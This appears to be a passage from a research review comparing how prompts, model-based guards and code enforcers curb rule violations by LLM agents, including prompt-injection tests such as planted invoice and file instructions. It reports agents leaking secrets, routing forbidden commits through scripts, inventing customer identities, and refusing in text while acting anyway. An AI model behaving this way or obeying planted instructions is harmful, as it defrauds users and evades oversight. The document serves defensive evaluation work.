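Reddy and colleagues and Palumbo and colleagues both split the tasks by whether a gate intervened in the arm with enforcement. An agent doesn't behave identically each time, so a task with no attempted violation in that arm may well have had one in the arm without enforcement. The overall comparison doesn't have this problem, because it includes every task.

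### Rejected calls that were correct

Reddy and colleagues audited their gates by comparing each rejected call with the benchmark's reference solution. They counted a rejection as correct if the reference solution avoids that call and as false if it makes the call. The audit covered the four gates and a fifth candidate. All 161 rejections by the cancellation gate were correct. Of the baggage gate's 42 rejections, 40 were false.

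They also removed one gate at a time from the set of five. Removing the cancellation gate lowered success by only two points, although they attribute almost the whole gain to it. Removing any one of the other four raised success by three to six points. Installing all five gates could therefore result in fewer completed tasks than installing a well-chosen subset, though some of the other four did block real violations.

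A reference solution is an imperfect standard for such an audit, because a call that appears in it can still break a rule if the agent makes it too early. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* gives an example from its airline tests. The reference solution to one task upgrades a basic-economy reservation and then changes its flights. The agent requested the flight change before the upgrade, and the gate correctly blocked it because the policy forbids flight changes in basic economy. The audit of the gate that requires agents to read a record before writing to it shows 20 false rejections out of 90, and some of these may also be calls that the agent made too early.

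### The block and the message that comes with it

When an agent succeeds after a block, the reason given with the block may have helped. FORGE's test on MALADE, a system of five cooperating agents that looks for links between drugs and health outcomes, shows this especially clearly.

MALADE gets its evidence from drug labels published by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The policy required the agent that queries the FDA's database to get approval through a registration tool before querying it in each new session. Palumbo and colleagues gave the system three questions, including whether beta blockers reduce deaths after a heart attack. They ran each question five times per arm, using GPT-4.1.

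Without FORGE, the agents queried the database 40 times without approval, and all 15 runs contained at least one violation. With FORGE, they made no unapproved queries. FORGE blocked 40 attempts, after which the agents registered and tried again. All 15 answers were correct both with and without FORGE. The extra steps raised the mean duration from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds and the mean cost from 5.9 to 7.1 cents.

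The agents attempted the same number of violations in both arms, so they were no more compliant on the first try under FORGE. They changed course after FORGE blocked them with a rejection message that named the registration tool and instructed them to keep calling it until they had approval. Palumbo and colleagues describe the agents without FORGE as working under prompt-based instructions, but do not reproduce the prompt. Since these agents broke the rule in every run, they may never have received such an explicit instruction. If so, the 40 violations would be weak evidence of how well a clear prompt works. A third arm, with the text of the rejection message in the prompt and no enforcement, would have settled this.

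(The data were public drug labels, so the violations did no harm in themselves. The rule stood in for the kind of approval that a hospital might require before an agent opens patient records.)

Reddy and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation. Their gates return a structured reason with every rejection, and they did not compare this with a bare refusal. They also did not test a more forceful prompt. They argue that prompting could not help where a customer lies about the facts, because the model is then mistaken about the booking and not about the rule. I don't think this follows from

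 the experiment, because the gates read only data that the agent can read too. An instruction to believe the database over the customer might well have helped.

Other parts of the set-up can also differ between the arms. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tests five models on 278 τ²-Bench tasks with and without a guard, but the arm with the guard also has a separate model call that simulates a trusted confirmation screen. If agents do better in that arm, the screen may be part of the reason.

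Researchers can use two arms to estimate the combined effect of everything they added, given the prompt they started with. That may be enough for an operator deciding whether to install a gate. But it doesn't show how much of the improvement a better prompt would have achieved, or how an agent would behave if the rules existed only in code.

### A verifier that is itself a model

Some experiments that appear to test code enforcement actually test a model-based guard. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tests such a guard on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench, with two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In the baseline arm, the model calls tools directly. In the other two arms, the same model also acts as a planner and as a verifier that judges each proposed action. All agents have the policy in their own prompts, but the verifier is given the policy text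 in only one of the two arms.

If the verifier rejects an action, the agent can revise it. After three rejected attempts in one turn, the last proposal goes through anyway, so even a verifier that recognised every violation could not guarantee zero violations. Proposals went through this way in only 28 runs, fewer than 1.5% of those with a verifier.

Sah and colleagues divide task success into safe success (called safe completion in the NOMOS tests) and unsafe success, where the agent completes the task but breaks a rule. Each airline row below covers 150 runs and each retail row 345.

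| Domain | Model | Arm | Total success | Safe success | Unsafe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-OSS-20B | No verifier | 22.7% | 0.0% | 22.7% |
| Airline | GPT-OSS-20B | Verifier with policy | 23.3% | 0.0% | 23.3% |
| Airline | GLM-4-9B | No verifier | 28.7% | 0.7% | 28.0% |
| Airline | GLM-4-9B | Verifier with policy | 25.3% | 4.7% | 20.7% |
| Retail | GPT-OSS-20B | No verifier | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.2% |
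| Retail | GPT-OSS-20B | Verifier with policy | 21.5% | 0.6% | 20.9% |
| Retail | GLM-4-9B | No verifier | 4.9% | 2.6% | 2.3% |
| Retail | GLM-4-9B | Verifier with policy | 5.5% | 2.9% | 2.6% |

The GPT-OSS-20B agent completed about a fifth of its tasks, but nearly all of those successes contained a violation, and the verifier hardly changed this. With the verifier, GLM-4-9B's safe success on airline tasks rose by four points, while its total success fell by about three. Safe success was slightly higher still, at 5.3%, when the verifier ran without the policy, so the policy text brought no visible benefit.

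Most of the violations involved identifiers that the agent had made up. In one retail run, the customer was reluctant to give personal details, so the agent looked up a "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The tool accepted this, the agent gained access to an account, and the benchmark scored the run as a success. Sah and colleagues propose a code check that would reject any identifier not found in an earlier tool result, but they did not test it.

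The abstract also reports that the verifier intercepted up to 94% of non-compliant actions, but in the table, unsafe success in the same setting (GPT-OSS-20B in retail) fell only from 21.2% to 20.9%. These figures are hard to reconcile. Probably the verifier missed most of the invented identifiers and the 94% does not include them. The rule that lets the last proposal through applied too rarely to explain the gap.

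Sah and colleagues use the term "verifier tax" for the length and computation that checking adds to a run. The arms with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as the baseline. Much of the increase comes from running a planner and a verifier at every step, whether or not the verifier blocks anything. A code check needs no model call, which is one reason FORGE added less than 4% to the cost of a customer-service run.

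Checking can also use up an agent's limited turns, but the evidence on this is mixed. With a limit of 30 turns, GLM-4-9B completed 28.7% of airline runs without a verifier and 25.3% with a verifier that had the policy. Counting only runs completed within 15 turns, the order reverses, with 17.3% completed without the verifier and 20.7% with it. In a separate series of retail runs, GPT-OSS-20B's success rate rose from 3.2% with 15 turns to 5.2% with 30, then did not improve with limits of up to 80. The same model had completed about 21% of retail runs in the main experiment, also with a 15-turn limit. Sah and colleagues caution against comparing the two sets of runs because the simulated customer behaves differently each time, but a sevenfold difference seems too large for that to explain.

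They also conclude that agents rarely recover from a block, but the low recovery rate mostly reflects how seldom these models finish any task. Agents completed 18.7% of the runs in which the verifier had rejected something and no tool had returned an error, only slightly below the 21.3% they completed in runs with neither a rejection nor an error. The stronger models in the FORGE tests completed 76.5% of the airline runs and 82.4% of the retail runs in which FORGE had blocked an action.

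*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, calls the verifier tax the most consequential single-study finding in its collection, but rates the certainty as very low because nobody has independently replicated it. The survey interprets the finding as evidence that agents look for other ways around a safety check. The behavior Sah and colleagues describe is less alarming, since their agents mostly repeat themselves or stall after a rejection.

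### Phone settings checked against written rules

*PowerLens* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest reductions in violations. The system saves battery power on Android phones by adjusting 18 settings, including screen brightness and location accuracy, to suit what the user is doing. Its rules are written in a formal logic. One requires accurate location while a navigation app is open, and another limits brightness when the battery is below 10%.

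Without the check, 17.0% of the model's proposed actions broke a rule. With it, 0.59% did, a reduction of 96.5%. These rates are per action, not per run. The rate before checking was highest for meeting apps, at 28.6%, because the model often tried to save power by switching off something the call needed.

In the system Feng and colleagues describe, a language model compares each proposed action with formal rules, and a further call to the model then turns the approved actions into commands. They call the check deterministic, but in this report's terms it is a model-based guard. The same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, also proposes the actions.

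They attribute the remaining 0.59% to unusual combinations of settings that no rule covers. If so, reducing it further would require new rules rather than stricter application of the existing ones. However, they define a violation as an action that breaches one of the system's hard rules, so a combination that no rule covers can't be a violation. Either they counted violations using a broader definition than the one they state, or the checking model missed some breaches. A program that evaluated the formulas directly would have ruled out the second possibility.

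In a stress test, Feng and colleagues gave the model that proposes actions hostile instructions, such as to disable all services immediately regardless of the consequences. Without the check, 24.5% of its actions were violations. A check with only hard rules reduced this to 7.9%. Adding rules that depend on the user's activity, such as allowing less accurate location indoors but not during navigation, reduced it to 1.6%. The checking model stayed the same, so much of the risk that remained under the hard rules came from gaps in the rules. The test does not show how well the check would work if the hostile instructions also reached the checking model.

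## Experiments in which an attacker tries to cause a violation

The most hostile users in the customer-service tests were customers who lied or kept pressing after a refusal. Other experiments include an attacker who tries to make the agent break a rule. The attacker can be the user, as in PolicyGym's violation-seeking requests, or someone who never talks to the agent but plants instructions in content it will read.

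### How a document can redirect an agent

A language model receives the operator's instructions, the user's request and the results of its tool calls as one long text. Labels mark where each part came from, but nothing forces the model to treat an invoice or a web page only as information. If the invoice contains a sentence that reads like an instruction, the model may follow it as if the owner had written it. The fraudster only has to get an invoice into the folder and needs no access to the company's systems. The agent then uses its own valid permissions, so the payment looks like any other to the bank.

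The attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker's goal is scored as reached. It doesn't measure how often attacks happen, because every run it counts contains one. A violation rate on ordinary tasks measures accidents, and an agent can do well on one rate and badly on the other. For example, an agent that ignores every planted instruction could still put too much information in an email or send it to the wrong audience. Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) tested agents for data leaks on 12 realistic tasks with no attacker, because agents can also expose sensitive information when the request is innocent. To predict how many violations to expect in use, an operator would need both rates and the share of runs that attackers will target. Experiments with an attacker don't measure that share.

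### Five attempts to leak a secret file

In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, the current version of the FORGE paper, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) gave an agent an email tool and files at four levels of secrecy. In the attack, the user asks for a summary of a document about an outside company. The document contains planted instructions to send top-secret merger plans to an outside address. In the benign task, the agent summarises a quarterly report for a colleague with sufficient clearance. The agent used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, and each arm had five trials of both tasks.

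With only a prompt that prohibited leaks, the agent sent out the merger plans in all five trials. The agent never sent them under any of the three policies enforced with FORGE. It completed the benign task every time in all four arms.

Two of the enforced policies use a military secrecy model from the 1970s, under which an agent may read only files at or below its own clearance and may write only to recipients with at least that clearance. The two policies give the agent different clearances. The remaining policy blocks an external email if both untrusted and sensitive content may have influenced it, as in the vendor example above.

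The policies stopped the attack at different points. With top-secret clearance, the agent tried nine times to email outsiders, and FORGE blocked every email. With secret clearance, the agent never saw the merger plans, because FORGE blocked its nine requests to list top-secret files. It still tried to send two external emails, which FORGE also blocked. Under the policy that tracks influence, the agent could read everything, and FORGE blocked six emails. Keeping the file from the agent gives the best protection of the three, since an agent can't leak a secret it has never read, even through an unmonitored channel.

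The benign task was too easy to show how often the clearance policies would block legitimate emails. The writing rule compares the recipient's clearance with the agent's and ignores the email's content, so an agent cleared for top secret could not send even a lunch menu to a colleague with a lower clearance. The test did not include such a case because its only legitimate recipient had enough clearance.

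All five trials repeat the same attack on GPT-4.1-mini with the same prompt. They show that the attack works reliably in that setting, but provide little evidence about other attacks or better models. The zeros are more general, because they follow from the rules as long as FORGE intercepts every email. Without that argument, 0 out of 5 would be compatible with a high leak rate. For this reason, *SecureClaw* (2026), which tests another enforced boundary under attack, gives exact upper confidence bounds for its zeros.

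### What strictness costs on AgentDojo

Palumbo and colleagues also tested FORGE on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of banking, travel, Slack and general office tasks in which tool results can contain planted instructions. The agent used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and all the attacks followed one ready-made pattern. Each configuration had five sweeps of 97 benign tasks and 949 attacked runs, for a total of 485 benign and 4,745 attacked runs per configuration.

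They compared three defences. In tool filtering, a model reads only the user's request and lists the tools the task needs, and the agent can use no others. An attacker can still misuse any tool on the list. The information-flow policy, from a system called FIDES, blocks every consequential action once the agent has untrusted content in its context. It also blocks the agent from sending confidential content to destinations that aren't cleared for it. FORGE's provenance policy allows each action only if the user asked for that kind of action and its recipient or target comes from the user's request or a source the operator trusts.

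Suppose the bill-paying agent has just read the plumber's invoice. The information-flow policy now blocks all payments, because an outsider wrote the invoice. The provenance policy still allows payments to accounts in the company's own records, but blocks payments to an account number that appears only in the invoice. This prevents payments to the fraudster, but also to an honest new supplier whose account is not yet in the records.

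All the configurations in this table also repeat the user's request to the model after each batch of tool results, which is a purely prompt-based defence.

| Defence added to the repeated request | Benign tasks completed | User's task completed under attack | Attack success as AgentDojo scores it | Attack success counting only effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% | 14.1% |
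| Tool filtering | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Provenance policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Information-flow policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Tool filtering prevents most of the attacks and lowers benign task success by about ten points. The provenance policy prevents most of the remaining attacks and lowers benign task success by another eleven points. The information-flow policy lowers it by a further 29 points, with no measurable further reduction in successful attacks on these tasks.

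Almost all the lost tasks come from runs in which FORGE refused an action. Under the provenance policy, 151 of the 485 benign runs had a refusal, and the agent completed the task in 36 of them. Under the information-flow policy, 287 had a refusal, and the agent completed the task in 10. In the runs without refusals, agents completed 80% and 76% of the tasks respectively, not far below the 83.7% without a runtime defence. In the airline tests, by contrast, agents completed the task in about three quarters of the runs with a block, because a permitted solution usually remained. In a benign AgentDojo run, the refused action is often the one the user wanted, and the agent has no other way to do it.

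Whether the provenance policy is worth its cost depends on how common attacks are. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 runs contain an attack like those in the benchmark. Moving from tool filtering to the provenance policy would prevent about three successful attacks and lose about 1,085 completed tasks, or some 370 tasks per attack prevented. A bank might accept that for large transfers, but few people would accept it for an assistant that books meeting rooms. (The 1% is invented, and an operator would also have to weigh how much each attack and each failed task costs.)

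Repeating the request, with no other defence, cut attack success from 25.2% to 14.1% and raised benign task success from 79.0% to 83.7%. It also made every other configuration more resistant to attacks. Using the plain agent as the baseline would have meant attributing to the enforcement program an improvement that a change to the prompt could deliver.

### Counting attempts or effects

The 0.9% attack success rate for the provenance policy overstates what the attackers achieved. Of the 43 successes in 4,745 attacked runs, 33 come from a single Slack attack that AgentDojo scores by the calls an agent attempts. FORGE refused all 110 calls the attacker wanted in those runs. Counting only attacks that took effect leaves 10 successes, or 0.2%. The same correction lowers the information-flow policy's count from 30 (0.6%) to 12 (0.3%). The provenance policy then has the lower rate, but a difference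 of two runs is too small to be meaningful.

AgentDojo scores the other attacks by their results, so 0.9% is neither a rate of attempted violations nor a rate of executed ones. Both rates would be useful, because the executed rate shows how well the whole system protects and the attempted rate indicates how much would go wrong if the enforcer had a gap or were switched off.

All the remaining successes under both policies are the recommendations of an attacker's hotel mentioned earlier, which FORGE can't block because they are in the agent's final answer. The benchmark checks only for the hotel's name, so it could also count an answer that warned against the hotel, but the agent did recommend it in the three runs that Palumbo and colleagues inspected. Repeating the request, a prompt-based defence, reduced these successes by nearly three quarters, from 36 to 10 under the provenance policy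 and from 46 to 12 under the information-flow policy.

This breakdown is a reason for caution about small residual rates elsewhere. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes another defence, LlamaFirewall, with a remaining attack success rate of 1.75%, and attributes it to adaptive adversaries who find alternative paths. That may be right, but the cause can't be determined from the percentage alone. FORGE's residual rate came from a scoring rule and an unmonitored channel, and none of it required an adaptive attacker.

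When nothing blocks an agent's actions, the measured violation rate can be higher if testers check the effects of those actions instead of the transcript. Vaughan (2026) describes REDAgentBench, a benchmark by Chen and colleagues with 1,661 attack cases in sandboxed email, banking, browser, workspace and file services. Chen and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.6, and found an average attack success rate of 65.69%. Judging harm from the transcript of a run instead of the final state of the sandbox lowered the rate by 7.73 to 11.72 percentage points. If that gap applies to the overall average, judging from transcripts would miss roughly 12 to 18% of the harmful executions.

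TechInformed reports that *Mind the GAP* (2026), a study of six frontier models, found cases in which a model refused a harmful request in its text while its tool calls carried out the forbidden action. A test that scored only the text would count these cases as refusals.

Inspecting only the final state also misses effects that an agent later undoes, such as a permission that it widens and then restores. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents that scores harm this way, acknowledges this limitation. Each of its cases also tests for only one designated harm. To detect effects that were undone, an experimenter needs a record of executed actions as well as the final state, especially when testing policies about temporary access.

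### A reminder before the action

Vaughan takes REDAgentBench as evidence that telling an agent about a constraint does not enforce it. In 17.92% of the confirmed harmful executions, the agent had stated the relevant constraint before breaking it. By the strictest count, the agent had also acknowledged that the action was still prohibited in 5.48% of them.

But another result from the same benchmark shows that prompts can help a great deal. Chen and colleagues replayed cases in which an agent had recognised a constraint and violated it anyway, adding a reminder of the specific policy, a more general self-reminder, or neutral text. The policy reminder prevented 368 of 434 harmful executions and lowered the rate by 74.19 percentage points. These figures are consistent with 496 replayed cases, with harm in 87.5% of them at baseline and 13.3% with the reminder. The self-reminder had a moderate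 effect and the neutral text almost none, so the improvement did not come simply from adding text.

FORGE's drug-label test lacked this kind of control, and its rejection message included exact instructions for what the agents should do next. The result suggests that an experiment with one vague prohibition in its prompt arm may greatly overstate the advantage of enforcing rules in code. The reminders would probably help less in ordinary use, because whoever wrote each one knew which constraint the case would test, while an operator with fifty rules has to work out which one matters before each action. A violation rate of around 13% would still be far too high for payments or medical records.

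The software around the model also affects the result. With the same Qwen-plus model, agents carried out 1,162 of the 1,661 harmful actions (about 70%) in the Hermes agent framework and 1,014 (about 61%) in Codex. (Vaughan's count and percentage for a third framework, OpenClaw, do not agree.) Vaughan plausibly attributes the lower rate in Codex to its sandbox and its handling of tool calls, but the frameworks may also differ in their prompts and in how they present tool results, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of enforcement.

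### A public contest with a $5,000 prize

The attacks described above came from prepared sets. Uchibeke also reports a live test called Vault, a contest in which members of the public try to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorised transfers. The company behind the Open Agent Passport runs the contest, and the company's enforcement program checks every transfer the agent proposes. By March 2026 there had been 1,151 sessions.

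On the easiest of five tiers, participants succeeded in 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%). On the hardest, all 879 attempts failed, and nobody had won the $5,000 prize. In the conclusion, Uchibeke uses these figures to contrast a model as the primary defence with deterministic enforcement. Readers could easily take them as the violation rates of a prompt and of code.

The enforcement program was active on both tiers and only its policy differed, so the experiment does not support that reading. The easy tier had high limits and allowed payments to anyone. The hard tier gave the agent no capabilities and a limit of $0. No transfer could satisfy that policy, however persuasive the participant was, so the zero was certain in advance if the check worked. The operator could have got the same result by removing the transfer tool. Uchibeke reports no legitimate transfers on either tier, but a real customer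 could not have paid a bill on the hard tier.

The contest still gives some information about the model. On the easy tier, the model never proposed a transfer in 202 attempts, about a quarter of the total. It proposed one in the other 586, and the program allowed 581 of the transfers. (Seven further wins date from before the program was fully connected.) In the hard tier's 879 attempts, the program denied 1,911 proposed calls, 150 of them because the requests were malformed. Participants evidently could get the model to act, and the program then stopped it. Because the participants wanted the money, these attempts test the connection between agent and enforcer better than a few scripted ones would.

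That evidence is also limited. Participants chose their own tier and could not see the policy, and Uchibeke notes that they mostly tried persuasion and did not attack the underlying protocol. A more informative contest would use a policy that permits some transfers, include customers with genuine bills, state the same rule to the model in both arms, and enforce it in code in only one. The middle tiers might come closer to this design, but Uchibeke gives success rates only for the two extremes and leaves the full analysis to a companion paper.

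### Attackers who keep trying

With a fixed attack set, the experimenter prepares the attacks in advance and counts how many succeed. A determined attacker behaves differently. He can try every attack in the set, keep the ones that work, change those that nearly work and invent new ones. His best result is at least as good as the best attack in the set, and therefore at least as good as the average that experimenters report. Sampling error aside, the published rate is a lower bound on what he can achieve against the same system. (It is not a lower bound on what happens in practice, since most real attackers may be lazier or less skilled than the people who write benchmarks.)

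Few attackers would stop after one email, and repetition alone can make a large difference when the defence depends on a model. If every attempt had an independent 3.1% chance of success, which is the rate for tool filtering, an attacker would have a 79% chance of succeeding at least once in fifty attempts. Real attempts are not independent, because some tasks are much more vulnerable than others, so the true figure could be quite different.

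*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports a month-long public competition in which expert attackers tried to make agents built on 22 models violate their deployment policies. Of the 1.8 million attacks submitted, over 60,000 (a little over 3%) succeeded. The organisers then built a benchmark from these data, on which attack success is close to 100% for all the agents and policies they tested. That rate is about thirty times higher because the benchmark uses selected attacks. Many of the successful attacks also worked on other models, and an attacker who can buy or copy a good one can start with a selected attack rather than an average one.

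When code enforces a fixed rule, an attacker gains nothing by repeating or rewording a call that the rule denies. The attacker has to find an action that the rules permit, a channel that the enforcer does not cover, or a fact that can be falsified. FORGE let an agent book the expensive Paris hotel because its rules permitted the booking. Only three such bookings went through, all without the repeated request, and they depended on the attacker's dates happening to match the user's. An attacker who had read the policy could choose matching dates, and FORGE would permit the booking every time.

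## Replaying recorded actions through different enforcers

An agent rarely makes exactly the same calls twice, so chance accounts for some of the difference between the arms of a live experiment. Researchers can remove this variation by recording an agent's proposed actions once, labelling each one permitted or forbidden, and passing the same recording through several enforcers. Any difference in the results then comes from the enforcers.

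In the invented payment test, 20 of the 100 inviting runs in the prompt-only arm contained a transfer over $500. An experimenter could save those runs, apply a model-based guard and a code check to every call, and count how many of the 20 each would have stopped. They could test another enforcer later without running the agent again. They could also make the guard stricter and recount from its saved answers.

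Replay can't test a rule in the prompt, because the rule works by changing what the agent proposes and a replay uses proposals that are already recorded. Testing the rule requires running the agent again. Studies that put a prompt and a guard in the same table have often measured them differently.

### Where a recording stops being evidence

A replay shows what an enforcer decides about a call but gives little evidence of what the agent would do next. After a block, a live agent might retry, split the payment, ask the owner or give up. The recording continues as if the call had gone through.

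*From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026), a benchmark of enforcement for agents that use the Model Context Protocol, analyzes runs in which a rule had denied 241 calls that would have changed data, and tests what would have happened if the rule had approved them all. Executing each call separately, on a copy of the state just before it, achieved five additional attacker goals and caused three tool errors. But once the first denied call in a run is approved, the rest of the recording no longer applies, because the agent produced it after learning that the call had failed. Executing only the first denied call in each run leaves 110 calls and four additional attacker goals instead of five. The other 131 calls, more than half of the total, came after the recording had stopped matching the situation under test.

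Wu and Gong argue that for measuring detection, replaying recorded calls is equivalent to checking them live. Their checker gave the same verdicts both ways on all 2,975 calls they compared, as expected of a deterministic program. But the comparison covers only calls the agent made, and if a call had been blocked, the agent might have gone on to make different ones.

Recordings can also be incomplete. *Hearsay* (2026) compares the calls a model sent with the records that coding agents saved. One agent, SWE-agent, left 37 of 412 calls (9.0%) out of its record. It had discarded 21 because the model sent several calls at once and rejected 14 because they contained an argument it does not accept. The other two are unexplained. Most of the missing calls therefore probably never ran, so a count of executed violations might still be right. But a count of attempted violations could be too low, because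 an enforcer can't check a call that isn't in the recording.

Labels should describe what the agent did, not what the test case was meant to provoke. When Wu and Gong reviewed 600 recorded runs by hand, they changed 32 labels (5.3%), partly because some agents had avoided the intended violation and others had broken a rule in a case designed to be safe.

### A trained guard on PolicyGym

Shang and colleagues at AWS built PolicyGym from simulated applications with resettable databases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the requests, and Claude Sonnet 5 acted on them without seeing the policy. The researchers executed its calls and recorded the effects. A code checker and a language model then judged whether each call complied with the policy, and a human reviewer approved the language model's label or discarded the case.

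The resulting test has 1,070 "in-domain" episodes, from groups of scenarios that also supplied training data, and 304 "out-of-domain" episodes from other groups. Half the episodes in each set are threat episodes, which contain a violation, and half are benign. A threat episode counts as a successful attack if at least one forbidden call executes before the enforcer blocks anything. A benign episode counts as rejected if the agent refuses the request or the enforcer blocks any call.

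| Arrangement | Threat episodes with a violation, in-domain | Benign episodes rejected, in-domain | Threat episodes with a violation, out-of-domain | Benign episodes rejected, out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 without the policy | 98.50% | 0.00% | 99.34% | 0.00% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with the policy | 14.77% | 8.79% | 13.16% | 9.21% |
| Phi-4 as guard | 14.95% | 28.41% | 17.11% | 31.58% |
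| GPT-6-luna as guard | 16.64% | 15.14% | 13.82% | 19.08% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as guard | 10.47% | 5.23% | 14.47% | 6.58% |
| Qwen3-14B as guard, before training | 19.63% | 3.55% | 17.11% | 1.97% |
| Qwen3-14B as guard, after training | 8.22% | 7.48% | 7.89% | 5.92% |

The 98.50% figure was almost certain in advance, because the threat half could include only episodes in which the agent had broken the policy when running without it. The figure does not measure how often such an agent breaks rules in ordinary work.

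With the policy in its prompt, the same model broke a rule in 79 of the 535 in-domain threat episodes (14.77%) and refused 47 of the 535 benign requests. The trained guard let violations through in 44 of the threat episodes (8.22%) and blocked a call in 40 of the benign ones. Shang and colleagues report this as a 44% relative reduction in violations, but they note that the two setups work differently. The agent with the policy chose its own actions, so it could refuse, ask for approval or find a permitted alternative. The guard judged a fixed list of calls from an agent that knew none of the rules. The 8.22% is therefore the share of an uninformed agent's violating episodes that the guard failed to stop, while the 14.77% is the share of requests on which an informed agent broke a rule.

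The rejection rates differ in a similar way. A live agent can often recover from a wrongly blocked call, as FORGE's airline tests showed, but in the replay one such block makes the whole benign episode count as rejected.

Most operators would want both a prompted rule and a guard, but PolicyGym doesn't report a violation rate for the two together. If the agent and the guard made mistakes independently, about 1.2% of in-domain threat episodes would end in a violation (14.77% of 8.22%). The true rate is probably higher, because both models read the same request.

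The guard's strictness matters at least as much as its training. For each call, it returns one of five levels, from "pass" to "block", and in the main results only "block" stops the call. Shang and colleagues also counted the saved outputs again, treating "verify" and anything stricter as stopping the call.

| Qwen3-14B guard, in-domain | Level that stops a call | Threat episodes with a violation | Benign episodes rejected |
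|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | "Block" only | 19.63% | 3.55% |
| After training | "Block" only | 8.22% | 7.48% |
| Before training | "Verify" or stricter | 3.18% | 14.58% |
| After training | "Verify" or stricter | 2.99% | 12.52% |

Under the strict setting, training prevented only one more of the 535 violations, but it also reduced the number of benign episodes stopped by 11. The untrained guard had already flagged nearly all the violating calls, but it often answered "verify" instead of "block". Its 8.22% corresponds to about one missed attack in twelve, but the same answers give one in 33 if the operator accepts more false alarms.

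PolicyGym has no arm with a code check, which Shang and colleagues list as a limitation. Adding one would not have been informative. They kept only the cases that their code checker could judge, which removed about 30% of the 2,160 candidates before human review. If the same checker had been one of the enforcers, it could not have missed a violation, because its verdicts helped determine which violations were in the test.

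The training data allow a rough comparison between a model's judgment and the checker's. Claude Sonnet 5 could see the outcome of each call, but it labelled 180 of the checker's 1,095 violations (16%) compliant and flagged 11 calls that the checker had passed. Nobody has settled which verdict was right in all of these cases. The checker could not reach a verdict in a further 275 of the 3,311 records (8%).

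The trained guard did much worse on applications it had not been trained on. In a pilot with 180 cases from a different simulated environment, it missed only 2 of 90 violations but blocked 43 of 90 compliant calls. On VIOLA, a set of recorded multi-agent runs, it raised a false alarm in 12 of the 18 benign runs.

### Code that misses most violations

A deterministic code check can still miss most violations. Zheng and colleagues compared several enforcers, including their own kernel-level program, ActPlane, on recorded work by coding agents.

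The study used 38 rules from 15 software projects. For each rule, a coding agent produced five recordings, or traces. Two comply with the rule and three break it in different ways, for a total of 76 compliant and 114 violating traces. If the rule is to run the tests before committing code, the agent might run the commit command without running the tests (a direct violation), or write a script that commits and run it later. In the hidden version, the agent runs a harmless-looking command that triggers the forbidden action from an auxiliary file.

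The replay captures some of the agent's reaction because a live agent continues for up to five steps after each recording ends. A language model then judges the result. In a violating trace, the judge counts a success if the enforcer intervened and the agent learned of the violation, so that it could try to comply. In a compliant trace, any report, warning or block related to the permitted action counts as a false alarm.

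| Enforcer | How it works | Successes in 114 violating traces | False alarms in 76 compliant traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter | A language model judges each tool call | 44 | 28 |
| Pattern matching | Code searches tool calls for forbidden patterns | 38 | 28 |
| FIDES | Code tracks information flow between tool calls | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without explanations | Code checks actions in the kernel | 27 | 1 |
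| ActPlane | The same, with an explanation for the agent | 86 | 18 |

ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations, while the prompt filter, pattern matching and FIDES detected between 34% and 40%. Pattern matching and FIDES are fixed programs, but they did no better than the prompt filter, which uses a language model. The pattern matcher applies its patterns without error, but it misses a commit made inside a script. The enforcers that work on tool calls caught almost none of the hidden violations.

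The size of the gap depends on the mix of traces. Two thirds of the violations are indirect because Zheng and colleagues wanted to test paths that earlier benchmarks had left out. On direct violations, all the enforcers performed about equally well. A check in the kernel would add little for an agent that can only call a few banking tools, but it could help a lot if the agent writes and runs its own programs.

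ActPlane had a detection rate of 77.2% in Zheng and colleagues' test, but this does not mean that it prevented 77.2% of the violations. Some ActPlane rules block an action before it happens, others stop the program just afterwards, and others only notify the agent. A notification can count as a success in the replay even if the forbidden action has already taken effect, so the test does not give a rate of executed violations. When the team had a model translate 607 policies into ActPlane rules, two thirds of the clauses only notified the agent.

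The results for the version without explanations show how much the judge's definition matters. This version detected 75.4% of the violations, nearly as many as the full version, but had only 27 successes instead of 86, because an agent that is denied without a reason often doesn't learn what it did wrong. False alarms fell from 18 to 1 under the same rules, probably because the agent and the judge never saw the warnings that a notifying rule would have produced.

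Many of ActPlane's errors came from translating the rules. Of the 18 false alarms, 17 came from rules that the translating model had made too broad. Zheng and colleagues then showed the translator the 28 violating traces that ActPlane had handled incorrectly and let it revise each rule once. With the new rules, ActPlane handled 26 of the 28 correctly. The kernel can evidently catch most of these actions if the rules describe them correctly, but the translator had already seen the traces used in the retest. The new rules may also cause more false alarms, which the rerun couldn't detect because it covered only the violating traces.

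ActPlane also had gaps in a live test on 361 office and personal-assistant tasks that require an unsafe action. A model wrote rules for each task from its description alone, which often named the file or command to protect. The agent behaved unsafely in 106 tasks without ActPlane, and the unsafe action still went through in 28 of those when ActPlane was running. Some of the 28 involved harmful chat messages or file contents, which ActPlane does not check. In others, the rule was correct but the agent uploaded a file or changed a database inside a separate service that ActPlane does not monitor, so complete mediation failed. ActPlane also intervened in 16% of the tasks the agent had completed safely without it.

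### When the enforcer lacks the facts

Wu and Gong ran their five models on 60 safe control cases and 60 risky cases where, as with the onboarding folder, the agent can't see the decisive fact. They ran the agents first without a policy and then with the organisation's general rules in the prompt. The second prompt still did not identify the restricted documents or inactive contacts.

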